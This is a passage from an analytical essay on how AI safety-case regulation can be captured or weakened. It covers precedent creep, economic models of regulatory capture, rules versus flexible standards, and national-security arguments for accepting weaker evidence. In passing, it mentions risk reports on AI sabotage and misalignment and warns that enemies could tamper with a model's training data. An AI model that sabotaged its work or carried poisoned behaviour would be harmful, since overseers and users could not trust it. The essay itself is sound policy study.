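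Once a product is in use, its users may also oppose its withdrawal. The comparison of expedited approvals gives the example of midodrine, a drug of questionable efficacy that the American authorities found difficult to withdraw because doctors, patients and professional organisations appealed. A company whose customers had built their business around an AI model could probably count on similar support. The law can also make withdrawal harder. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes the American process for withdrawing accelerated approvals as lengthy and unduly constrained until a law of December 2022 streamlined it. A regulator that approves such an AI model at 0.84, intending to withdraw it if the missing tests go badly, may therefore find that withdrawal takes much stronger evidence than refusal would have.

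The confidence score a safety case receives can depend on who reviews it. If three honest experts would give the same case 0.82, 0.85 and 0.91, whoever picks the expert can decide the outcome, and the choice won't look improper because all three are qualified. Barrett and colleagues warn that outsiders will struggle to trust scores based on subjective judgements that nobody can reproduce. They recommend including challengers from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws, but a developer with a say in choosing reviewers may prefer someone with a less critical role.

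### How one approval leads to another

After a regulator has approved a case at 0.84, the next developer can ask why 0.83 isn't enough. Developers have good reason to cite earlier approvals and little reason to cite refusals, so precedents will tend to lower the standard. If the regulator agrees each time that a difference of 0.01 doesn't matter, the level it accepts falls from 0.90 to 0.80 in ten steps, and no single step looks like a change of policy.

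Under a procedure called 510(k), the US FDA uses precedent to clear medical devices. A device qualifies if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and the FDA rarely requires independent clinical evidence. According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, the key terms "intended use" and "indications for use" had no clear official definition. Applicants interpreted them permissively, reviewers used them inconsistently, and over time the precedents drifted so far that the FDA cleared significantly altered and even novel devices as equivalent to old ones.

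*Left to Their Own Devices* traces one such chain. In 1995 the FDA cleared a kit that tested for illicit drugs. Ten years later it cleared software that helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders as equivalent to the kit, and in 2008 it cleared a test for the origin of tumours as equivalent to the software. In all three products, a computer program compared samples with a database.

In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the chains of earlier devices behind 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh cited one earlier device but had 33 in its full ancestry. Of the 74 meshes whose records named an earlier device, 52 could be traced back to products on sale before 1976, when the law did not yet require proof of safety and effectiveness. Twelve descended from at least one of three meshes that had since been recalled for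 serious flaws in design or materials.

A mesh doesn't necessarily share its ancestor's flaw, and Zargar and Carr acknowledge that inherited flaws may be difficult to quantify. But Pai (2021) points out in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* that long chains of predicates also make it hard to work out why the FDA accepted a particular device as equivalent.

Safety cases should be less prone to this, because the developer has to argue in each one that the system itself is safe enough, whereas the legal test under 510(k) is comparison with an existing device. This protection weakens if the regulator lets developers argue mainly from similarity to earlier systems. A developer that releases a new version every few months will be tempted to do so, and a regulator with a backlog may be glad to allow it.

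### When caution wins

An undefined standard also lets a strict regulator demand more. In the example, a regulator could lawfully require 0.95 and refuse all 20 cases, although about 17 of the systems would have been safe. Developers could then fairly complain that nobody had told them what was enough.

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that has reason to be this cautious because it guards its reputation for protecting the public. The FDA's decision not to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, helped it gain wider powers in 1962. Carpenter's regulator prefers to learn more before granting an approval because approvals are hard to reverse.

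In the model, the harm observed during a review is *X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*), where *μ* is the product's true danger, *t* is time, and *σz*(*t*) is random noise with variance *σ*²*t*. If the regulator estimates the danger as *X*(*t*)/*t*, the standard error is *σ*/√*t*, so halving the error requires a review four times as long. Even after the benefits of approval seem to exceed the danger, the regulator waits to approve until those benefits also exceed the value of further information.

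Carpenter's model also makes capture harder to identify. Firms that submit many products can expect approval to be faster and more likely, even if their reputation for safety is below average, because the regulator knows them better. If a regulator accepts a ten-day test from an established developer but refuses the same test from a newcomer, the reason may therefore be familiarity rather than capture, though the test may still be too short.

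The regulators in both Leaver's and Carpenter's models worry about their reputations, but Leaver's are too generous and Carpenter's holds back, mainly because they expect criticism for different mistakes. Leaver's regulators fear a firm that can expose undue severity, while Carpenter's fears the harm that an approved product may do. Expected criticism can also move the bar for approval, which depends on how much weight the regulator gives a wrong approval relative to a wrong refusal. If it gives a wrong refusal only half the weight it should, because nobody will blame it for a useful product that never appeared, a bar of 0.90 rises to about 0.95.

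Regulators are therefore likely to be cautious where harm follows quickly and people can trace it to one product, as they could with thalidomide. A recent disaster will make regulators more cautious, and so will laws that make officials liable for wrong approvals but not for wrong refusals. Regulators are likely to be lenient where harm is slow, rare or hard to trace and a few large companies can turn a refusal into a political problem. Organised users who want the product can add to the pressure for approval, as patients' groups have done with drugs.

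When a catastrophe is very rare, leniency seems a greater danger than excessive caution until the first accident, after which the reverse may be true. An official who approves a weak case will probably have retired before anything goes wrong. Fear of blame may still restrain that official if the catastrophe would be bad enough to end careers, but a complaint from a minister this week is likely to have more influence.

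Both forces can also affect one regulator at once. It might require 0.95 from a small newcomer whose complaints the press will ignore, and 0.84 from a company with close ties to the government. The average is close to 0.90, so a critic who looked only at the average would not notice that the regulator had favoured the second company.

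## Whether flexible standards are easier to capture than precise rules

A regulator applying a precise rule could hardly hold a newcomer to a standard of 0.95 and a well-connected company to 0.84, because anyone could compare the two decisions with the rule. That seems a strong reason to prefer precise rules, although an industry that can't get lenient decisions under a strict rule may be able to get the rule itself written more leniently.

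A precise rule could either expose or permit the ten-day capability tests in the invented approvals. If the law required at least thirty days of testing, a regulator who accepted ten would be openly breaking it. The developers' best chance to influence the outcome would come earlier, while officials were still choosing the number. If the developers persuaded them to set the minimum at ten days, every later approval based on ten days of tests would comply with the law.

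### Favours, loopholes and lost expertise

Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with specific rules on nine counts, and regulatory capture is one of three that they think could favour either approach. They argue that a subjective review leaves more room for undue favours, and that a regulator who doesn't have to specify good safety practice may rely on the industry to explain it, and so develop less expertise of its own. But they also say that lobbyists may find it easier to influence rulemaking than the review of a safety case.

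The loss of expertise could do more damage in the long run than the favours. Officials who must specify how long a test should last have to find out, perhaps by running tests of different lengths and seeing when longer ones stop revealing new dangers. If they only read a developer's reasons for choosing ten days, they may never learn what thirty would have found, and after a few years they may be unable to disagree with the developer even if they want to. But reviewers can learn a good deal from reviewing, and Buhl and colleagues expect practice with safety cases to help build a regulator's capacity. That presumably depends on whether the reviewers rerun some of the tests or only read about them.

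Precise rules have loopholes. If a rule requires thirty days of tests, a developer could run them and then connect the model to powerful new tools the day after, which the drafters had not foreseen. A regulator with discretion could object, but one limited to checking that the tests were run could not, so a precise rule restrains strict regulators as well as lenient ones. It also gives developers little reason to do more than the rule requires. With a safety case, the developer has to show that the system is safe with those tools, but a weak argument may be accepted because the review is subjective. Buhl and colleagues think it is unclear which approach is easier for a developer to game.

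Developers could reasonably prefer either precise rules or flexible standards. Rules are often cheaper to comply with and let a company know where it stands legally, but badly drafted rules can force it to pay for useless precautions. An industry's support for flexible standards is therefore poor evidence that it expects to capture them.

Buhl and colleagues drew these possibilities from earlier writing on safety cases and on regulation by broad principles, not from measurements. They say neither approach is better in the abstract, but they think conditions in the frontier AI industry favour safety cases.

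### Why a firm pays for silence

Economists have a more exact account of how an agency's discretion becomes valuable to a firm. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) describe a monopoly, the agency that regulates it, and Congress, which sets the terms for both. Congress has neither the time nor the expertise to study the firm, so it relies on the agency's reports.

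In Laffont and Tirole's 1988 working-paper version, the firm's cost per unit is *β* − *e*, where *β* depends on its technology, which is either efficient or inefficient, and *e* is the managers' effort to cut costs. Congress sees the total cost but not *β* or *e*, so an efficient firm can pass itself off as an inefficient one. If its technology saves *Δβ* per unit, it can match the inefficient firm's costs with *Δβ* less effort and still collect the same payment. Its gain, which economists call a rent, is *ψ*(*e*) − *ψ*(*e* − *Δβ*), where *e* here is the effort Congress expects from an inefficient firm and *ψ* is the managers' disutility from effort.

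The agency investigates which technology the firm has, and may or may not find proof. It can't fake proof, but it can hide it and claim that the search failed. Congress can't tell the difference, because some searches do fail. When the agency has proof that the firm is efficient, the firm stands to lose its whole rent and will pay up to that amount for silence. An inefficient firm has no rent to protect, so it pays nothing. In Laffont and Tirole's account, the payment can be a bribe, a future job, or freedom from public criticism.

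Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for disclosure. A favour worth $1 to an official costs the firm more than $1, partly because bribes carry a risk of prosecution and officials would rather have money than dinners. If it costs the firm $1.60, the reward has to be at least the rent divided by 1.6. Congress can also shrink the rent by expecting less effort from firms that appear inefficient. Suppose an effort of *e* costs the managers *e*²/2 million dollars and *Δβ* is 4. If Congress expects an effort of 10, the rent is $32 million (50 − 18) and the agency needs a reward of $20 million. If Congress expects 8, the rent falls to $24 million (32 − 8) and the reward to $15 million. In the model Congress does both, and the public pays for it because firms that really are inefficient work less hard to cut their costs.

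Laffont and Tirole measure an agency's discretion by how much the regulatory decision varies with its report. Under a safety-case regime, the decision may vary a great deal, since the reviewer's verdict can determine whether the developer may sell the model at all. A developer whose ten-day test missed a dangerous capability has a lot to gain from a reviewer who keeps quiet about it. If a rule required thirty days of testing whatever the reviewer thought, the reviewer's silence would not help the developer. On this reasoning, a precise rule is harder to capture once it is in force, because the official applying it can do less for the developer.

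Laffont and Tirole also find that a blunt rule becomes more attractive as interest groups get better at channelling rewards to the agency. Under this rule, Congress closes any firm that can't match the efficient firm's costs. The rent disappears and nobody has a reason to pay the agency, but the public loses whatever an inefficient firm would have produced. The equivalent for AI would be to refuse every system that falls short of a fixed threshold, including some safe ones.

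When an agency's power lies in withholding information, people whom a dangerous model might harm have little influence over it, partly because they are poorly organised and partly because they want the information disclosed. Laffont and Tirole give the example of residents near a polluting firm. Residents who want the firm to produce less gain when the agency hides what it knows, because an uninformed Congress settles for lower output. The firm also prefers Congress to be uninformed, so its pressure on the agency adds to theirs. Residents who want the firm to install more pollution-control equipment gain from disclosure, so the agency has nothing to offer them by withholding information.

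The agency in this model finds hard proof, whereas a reviewer who calls a safety case adequate is making a judgement that nobody can verify. If a legislature paid reviewers for every flaw they reported, they would probably invent some. When Laffont and Tirole extend their analysis to information that nobody can prove, they find that some side payments may persist even under the best arrangement Congress can devise.

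In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress also wants what is best for the public, an assumption they call an oversimplification. If the industry influences the legislature as well, it can have the leniency written into the rule, and taking discretion away from the agency won't help. Their companion paper on regulatory institutions, also called *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), considers a regulator who may side with the industry, and a hearing at which advocacy groups can get a proposed rule changed. Part of its answer depends on how effective the advocacy groups are as watchdogs.

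### How much to leave to the agency

Legislatures delegate because agencies know more than they do, so restricting an agency wastes some of its knowledge. In *Delegation and Discretion*, Armstrong (1995) argues that limits stop an untrustworthy agency from following policies the legislature dislikes, but also stop a trustworthy one from following some it would welcome. The greater the risk that the agency is untrustworthy, the less discretion it should have.

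*How much discretion for risk regulators?* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2012) studies the same trade-off for firms whose activities can injure outsiders. Taking care makes an accident less likely, but nobody can verify how much care a firm takes. Congress delegates regulation to an agency that may view the industry differently from Congress. The agency can adapt its policies to what it knows about the potential harm, but those policies are too favourable to the industry. Hiriart and Martimort conclude that Congress should give the agency full discretion when the firm is solvent and only partial discretion otherwise.

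A likely reason is that a firm able to pay for the damage it causes can still have strong financial motives to take care, which limits the harm done by an agency that favors it. A firm that would go bankrupt avoids paying for some of the damage. The catastrophes Buhl and colleagues consider could kill tens of thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and few companies could pay for that. Frontier AI therefore looks closer to the case where the agency should have only partial discretion. A legislature might, for instance, fix the risk objective at 10⁻⁷ a year and let the regulator decide which arguments can support a claim to meet it.

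The scope for capture also depends on what the firm knows about the agency's findings, according to *Delegation, capture and endogenous information structures*, another model of how legislators delegate. A firm can hardly pay for silence about something it doesn't know the agency has found. In a safety-case regime, the developer writes the case and runs most of the tests, so it usually knows the weak points. It may know less about what a reviewer finds in separate tests, unless the reviewer tells it.

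### The cost of deciding in advance

A regulator can decide what "safe enough" requires in advance, by writing rules, or wait until a developer submits a safety case. Buhl and colleagues note that rules may take more resources to write and update, while safety cases take more to check because every review is different. Which approach takes fewer resources overall depends largely on how often the regulator will apply the same requirements.

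If a rule costs *R* to write and *r* per use, and a safety-case regime costs *S* to set up and *s* per review, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases exceeds (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*). With invented figures of $20 million to write the rule and $0.2 million per use, and $5 million to set up the safety-case regime and $1.7 million per review, the rule becomes cheaper after ten cases. If the technology changes so fast that the rule is out of date after six cases, the regulator must write another before the first has become cheaper than safety cases.

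A regulator may choose safety cases because they cost little at first, and then be unable to afford thorough reviews. It would have to accept more of each developer's argument without checking it, which could make capture easier. Rules that go out of date quickly are vulnerable in another way, because lobbyists can try to influence every revision.

Buhl and colleagues suggest combining flexible standards with precise rules. Regulators could use safety cases for the most advanced systems, learn from them which practices work, and turn those practices into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. The work of writing each rule would then be spread over more systems. The regulator would also have seen several developers' safety cases before writing a rule, which should make it harder for any one developer to mislead it. However, if the early reviews were too lenient, the rule could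 make that leniency permanent.

### Who gets heard when agencies write rules

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and take public comments on it before they issue the final rule. Researchers can therefore compare what commenters asked for with what they got.

Tran and colleagues recount conflicting findings on whether businesses have disproportionate influence on agency rules. Early studies found little evidence that they do. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, including *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006, with Jason Webb Yackee), found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But researchers using software to analyse large volumes of comments have found at most a weak link between what commenters request and what the rules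 contain.

An agency can consider a group's comments without being influenced by them. According to Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of the instances where an agency cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

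An agency may also follow a company's comment because the comment is right. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Large companies can afford to produce such comments, so they could gain influence even over an honest agency by giving it useful information.

In the AI consultations described earlier, businesses made surprisingly little use of this advantage. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments but set aside 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. They compared types of commenter, holding length constant and allowing for differences between consultations and for organisations that commented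 more than once.

Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which typically represent industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses and government sources at more than twice the rate. Businesses may leave the formal argument to their associations, in which case their own comments understate what the industry supplies.

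Tran and colleagues checked 779 commenters for citations to their own material and found that 38 of them accounted for about 55% of these citations. The 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. A regulator who counted footnotes could easily mistake the opinion of any one of them for a body of independent evidence.

The study measured what people submitted but could not measure its effect on regulators, partly because many of the consultations had not produced any regulation. Tran and colleagues also point out that the industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, so a company that submits a thin comment may be making its main case through those channels. The findings show that the industry's critics submit evidence when an agency asks for comments, but they don't show that rulemaking on AI is safe from capture.

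### One rule or twenty reviews

In an example with invented figures, an industry has 20 new models and a 10% chance of obtaining a lenient rule that covers all of them. If the regulator instead reviews each model separately, each developer has an independent 10% chance of getting a weak case approved.

| | One rule for 20 models | Twenty separate reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of weak approvals | 2 | 2 |
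| Chance of no weak approvals | 90% | 12% |
| Usual result when something goes wrong | All 20 approvals are weak | One to four approvals are weak |

If each weak approval adds the same small chance of a catastrophe, the overall risk to the public is about the same under a precise rule as under a flexible standard. The bigger difference is that the problem is easier to detect under a precise rule. If the rule is too lenient, the same mistake affects all 20 approvals and appears in a public document, so a critic who spots it can challenge them all at once. Under a flexible standard, two weak approvals among 20 look like ordinary errors, and a critic would have to find each one separately, probably without seeing the full safety case.

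The industry's chances may not be 10% in both systems. A lenient rule is worth more to the industry as a whole, but competitors share the benefit, so each company may hope that another will do the lobbying. Laffont and Tirole cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that each member of a small group has more at stake, and so more reason to lobby. A handful of AI developers could probably organise easily, but a developer seeking approval for its own model doesn't need to organise anyone, and it keeps the whole benefit.

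A developer may also oppose a lenient rule that would help its competitors more than itself, and it can say so in a public consultation. But it will seldom know enough about a competitor's safety case to object if the regulator approves it.

Under either system, industry can apply pressure at more than one stage. A regulator with a flexible standard still has to write guidance on what it will accept, as HSE does for its inspectors, and the industry can lobby over that guidance too. Officials still have to enforce precise rules, and the American offshore drilling regulator became a familiar example of capture while applying detailed rules. However, when an official ignores a precise rule, the breach is visible.

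Flexibility therefore mostly moves the pressure from rulemaking to individual decisions. It probably also makes the pressure more likely to succeed, because fewer people watch those decisions and a lenient one is harder to expose. This conclusion rests more on theory than on data, since the studies of comments cover only rulemaking, not reviews of safety cases. Precise rules would not necessarily make the public safer, because an outdated rule can let a dangerous model through without any lobbying.

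Much of the extra risk comes from secrecy, which regulators can reduce. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits. Critics and competitors could then dispute the regulator's reasons much as they can dispute a proposed rule, though only after the decision, unless the regulator published its reasons in draft.

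## The national-interest argument for accepting a weaker case

A regulator that had to publish its reasons for approving a weak safety case might answer that the country couldn't afford to wait. Ministers and developers have made parts of this argument in public. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Delaying a frontier model costs the country security or economic growth.
2. Rivals will not wait while the regulator asks for better evidence.
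3. The cost of delay can exceed the risk that approval on weaker evidence would add.
4. The regulator may count that cost when it judges whether a safety case is adequate.
5. A weaker case should therefore pass when delay would cost enough.

Claims 1 to 3 are sometimes true. The weakest step in the argument is the idea that the harm from delay has any bearing on whether a safety case is adequate.

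### What officials have said

In February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance told an international summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reported that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at about that time, and that the European Union backed away from rules that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy chief, said the EU wanted to cut red tape and boost competition and was not giving in to Vance.

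Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, went further in a January 2026 AI strategy memo for the Department of War, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals match what people want from it. He told officials to approach risk trade-offs as if the country were at war, and asked for the newest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In a speech that month, he said the department now treated barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

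Hegseth was talking about what the military buys and Vance about AI policy in general, so neither was telling a safety regulator to approve a particular safety case. President Trump's order to reform US nuclear regulation comes closer to such an instruction. Still, an official who agreed with Hegseth would probably want an AI regulator to accept less evidence.

### What a delay costs

Dean Ball, who used to work on AI policy in the White House, gave more detailed reasons for speed in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026). Developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Companies are also building data centres assuming they can sell AI to most of the world. Ball thinks that if the government let only a hundred or so companies use the best models, investors might panic,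 and the damage could spread to the energy and manufacturing firms counting on demand from AI.

Ball also argues that a country gets the economic and defensive benefits of frontier AI only by distributing it widely. He cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who holds that a general-purpose technology has to spread through society for the economy to benefit from it. Ball adds that developers need data from large-scale use to improve their safeguards. If so, delay could make models less safe.

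The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which the team defending the strategy argued, on security grounds, that the most dangerous risk is falling behind technologically and that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. Their opponents agreed that the United States needed to develop AI quickly, but doubted that rapid acceleration would make the country more secure and feared that it would lead to escalation.

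One problem with these arguments is that a developer's loss is not the same as the country's. Suppose a delay costs a developer $500 million in sales, and $450 million of that goes to competitors in the same country. The national loss is then closer to $50 million, plus whatever customers lose by using a slightly worse model. A regulator who accepted the developer's figure would overstate the country's lost sales tenfold.

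Fast deployment is also worth little if the system doesn't work. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes Hegseth's strategy for measuring success by the speed of adoption and ignoring reliability. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of AI's effect on military missions, but he did make speed the main test. Learning from real use works well for small failures that developers can correct, but much less well for a catastrophe.

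Ball mainly complains that nobody knows what the government requires before it will allow a release. He wants clear and predictable regulation, which is a better argument for defining "adequate" than for accepting a weaker safety case.

### Whether rivals would wait

The most careful defence of the claim about rivals is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as rewritten in February 2026. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Under the new version, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay that model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such arguments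 and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others carried on, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

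Critics saw this as a retreat. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They concede that the company had let people believe the promise was binding. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

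Even if Anthropic is right, its argument is about a company acting alone. A regulator can make every developer in the country wait, so competition between domestic companies gives it no reason to accept a weak case from any of them. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate. It also recommends that countries harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

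Foreign rivals are a more serious problem, but how serious depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. In November 2026 Anthropic put off pre-training its next model, the first and longest stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the decision as a pause in general releases.)

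On Amodei's figures, a six-week delay to every American model would use up between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. One such delay looks tolerable. Between five and nine would use up the whole lead if nothing else changed, so a regulator that added six weeks to every new model would eventually have to take the national-interest objection seriously. Anthropic's delay suggests that a leading developer can tolerate a six-week wait, though it doesn't prove that its rivals would have waited too.

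Anthropic hasn't abandoned the argument either. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

### When delay costs more than it saves

A regulator that refuses a weak case usually delays the model rather than banning it permanently, because the developer can do the missing tests and apply again. The regulator is therefore choosing between approving now and approving later, with better evidence and perhaps a safer model.

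Immediate approval is better than waiting for the tests only if *C* > (*p* − *q*)*H*, where *C* is the cost to the country of waiting, *H* is the cost of a catastrophe, and the tests and any resulting repairs would lower the probability of catastrophe from *p* to *q*. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting six weeks costs $50 million and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. If the tests and repairs would lower the probability by one in a thousand, waiting is worth $200 million, so the regulator should wait. If they would lower it by only one in 100,000, waiting is worth $2 million, so the regulator should approve the model immediately.

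So the cost of delay can exceed the added risk, and a regulator that never considered this would sometimes do harm. But a weak case leaves *p* − *q* unknown. A reviewer who thinks ten days of tests were too few doesn't know what longer tests would find. Weaker evidence therefore makes it harder to show that waiting for more isn't worthwhile. The formula also counts only expected money, and many people would give deaths extra weight because they are irreversible.

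Developers sometimes respond that a release adds little risk because equally dangerous models are already available. Anthropic calls this "marginal risk analysis". Suppose five companies sell equally dangerous models, and a terrorist needs only one of them. Withdrawing any single model would hardly reduce the danger, so each company can truthfully claim that its model adds almost no risk. A regulator that accepted this claim from all five would have approved the combined risk.

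The claim that the marginal risk is small can also be false. Williams and Freund warn that if Anthropic had kept both its promise to pause and the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to make this claim even when it was untrue. Under the new policy, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on this kind of reasoning.

### Who may accept the risk

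Even when waiting for a stronger case isn't worth it, someone must have the authority to accept the extra risk on everyone else's behalf. Khlaaf and Myers West argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025) that AI companies and AI safety organisations had taken this decision for themselves, using an arms race with China as their justification.

They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and helped to found modern risk analysis. In 1981 Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power plants should never exceed 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the level people accept in everyday life. He also proposed a design target of 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. In a country of 300 million people who were all equally exposed, that would mean 30,000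 deaths a year at the upper limit and 3 at the target. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people a year, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01.)

Starr's figures limit *individual risk*, the chance that a given person will die in a year, whereas the objective of 10⁻⁷ a year in Buhl and colleagues' example limits *societal risk*, the chance of a single event with many deaths. In the same country, a 10⁻⁷ yearly chance of an event that killed exactly 1,000 people would add only about 3 × 10⁻¹³ to each person's yearly risk, far below Starr's target. The same chance of an event that killed everyone would add 10⁻⁷, ten times the target. Both count as events with 1,000 or more deaths, so a regulator with only the societal objective would treat them alike.

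Khlaaf and Myers West care more about Starr's view of who should choose the numbers than about the numbers themselves. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. He regarded experts making that decision themselves as a sign of autocracy. He also thought that autocracies and armed forces put too much weight on societal risk, to protect the regime, while democracies consider individual risk as well. Starr had helped to develop the atomic bomb, supported its use against Japan, and worked on risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union, but Khlaaf and Myers West stress that he did not reason about risk as today's AI companies do.

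In older industries, a safety case shows that a system meets a limit already set by someone else. No society has agreed on such limits for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have filled the gap with "safety revisionism", which means using the vocabulary of safety engineering with looser meanings. They object that Google DeepMind's framework used safety cases to set the target itself, and that Anthropic planned to argue that its models wouldn't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number. By comparison, the strictest of the "safety integrity levels" that engineers use lets a protective system fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

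Khlaaf and Myers West concentrate on military uses. They think general tests of a model's abilities are poor evidence of whether it is fit for a particular mission. They cite the Israeli military's use of AI to translate intercepted messages and help choose targets in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic. They also warn that commercial models bring security flaws; an enemy could tamper with their training data, for instance. A country that lowered its safety standards to stay ahead of China could therefore end up weaker, which is the best objection to the idea that speed brings security. They add that lower military standards can spread to civilian systems such as policing. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on tolerable risks for AI, and armed forces to keep their existing safety standards.

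The best reply is that, by 2026, elected governments were making the arms-race argument themselves. Hegseth, who serves an elected president, accepted in writing the risks of imperfect alignment. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that the administration has also brought testing of models for national-security work inside the government and made assurance a term of its contracts. If society's representatives are supposed to decide how much risk to accept, it's hard to object in principle when they accept more of it. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say any limit must rest on a "risk-benefit trade-off", and military advantage is a benefit. They also grant that agreeing on limits can take years or decades, and ministers have to decide in the meantime.

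Khlaaf and Myers West's evidence also has weaknesses. They show that companies and their allies used the arms-race argument, but give little evidence that it caused a regulator to lower a limit it had been applying. They also dismiss many dangerous capabilities as speculative, which was easier to do in April 2025 than it is now. Since then, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei says this is typical of what AI is now uncovering across the industry.

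But the reply works only if a government admits that it is accepting more risk. It gives a regulator no reason to call a weak safety case strong.

### Accepting more risk or misdescribing the evidence

A regulator might still argue that it can consider the national interest when it judges adequacy. The word "adequate" doesn't rule this out, and the British ALARP test already considers cost, but only to decide whether a company must do more to reduce a risk. Neither cost nor urgency changes how large the remaining risk is or how informative ten days of tests are. A safety regulator is also poorly placed to judge how far behind a foreign rival is, so it would have to rely on the developer or a ministry, either of which may want the model approved.

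Suppose the risk objective is 10⁻⁷ a year and the evidence for a new model supports only 10⁻⁵. The model is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs the electricity grid, and ministers want it in use before a hostile country finds the same flaws.

The government could approve the model openly, with a minister signing an exemption. The exemption would state that the evidence supports a risk level of 10⁻⁵ and that the government accepts this for one year to protect the grid. The regulator would still record that the safety case had failed to meet the objective. Alternatively, the regulator could declare that the case adequately demonstrates a risk level of 10⁻⁷. Either way, grid operators would get the same model on the same day, with the same real risk.

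If the regulator chose the false finding, a hospital considering buying the model would believe it was a hundred times safer than the evidence supports. The next developer could cite the decision as proof that similar tests are enough for 10⁻⁷, even if its own model did nothing for the grid. If engineers repaired the grid after three months, the reason for taking the extra risk would be gone, but nobody would know to reconsider the approval, because the regulator never gave the grid as a reason. Legislators could not ask whether protecting the grid was worth a hundredfold increase in risk, because the regulator would not have acknowledged the increase.

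An open exemption can still be a terrible decision, and the people it endangers may live in countries that had no say in it. The government may also have to keep the details secret to avoid revealing the flaws to an enemy. But it can keep its reasons secret without recording a false level of risk.

Anthropic faced a similar choice over its own rules. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold that would have required a formal argument about the risks of misaligned AI. It admitted that ruling out a crossing required judgements "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards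 or even a pause.

Anthropic (2026) said that it could have defined the safeguards for future models so that they were easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the spirit of its new policy. Instead, it said openly that it might not be able to meet the higher standards alone. In its risk reports, it must now explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' systems.

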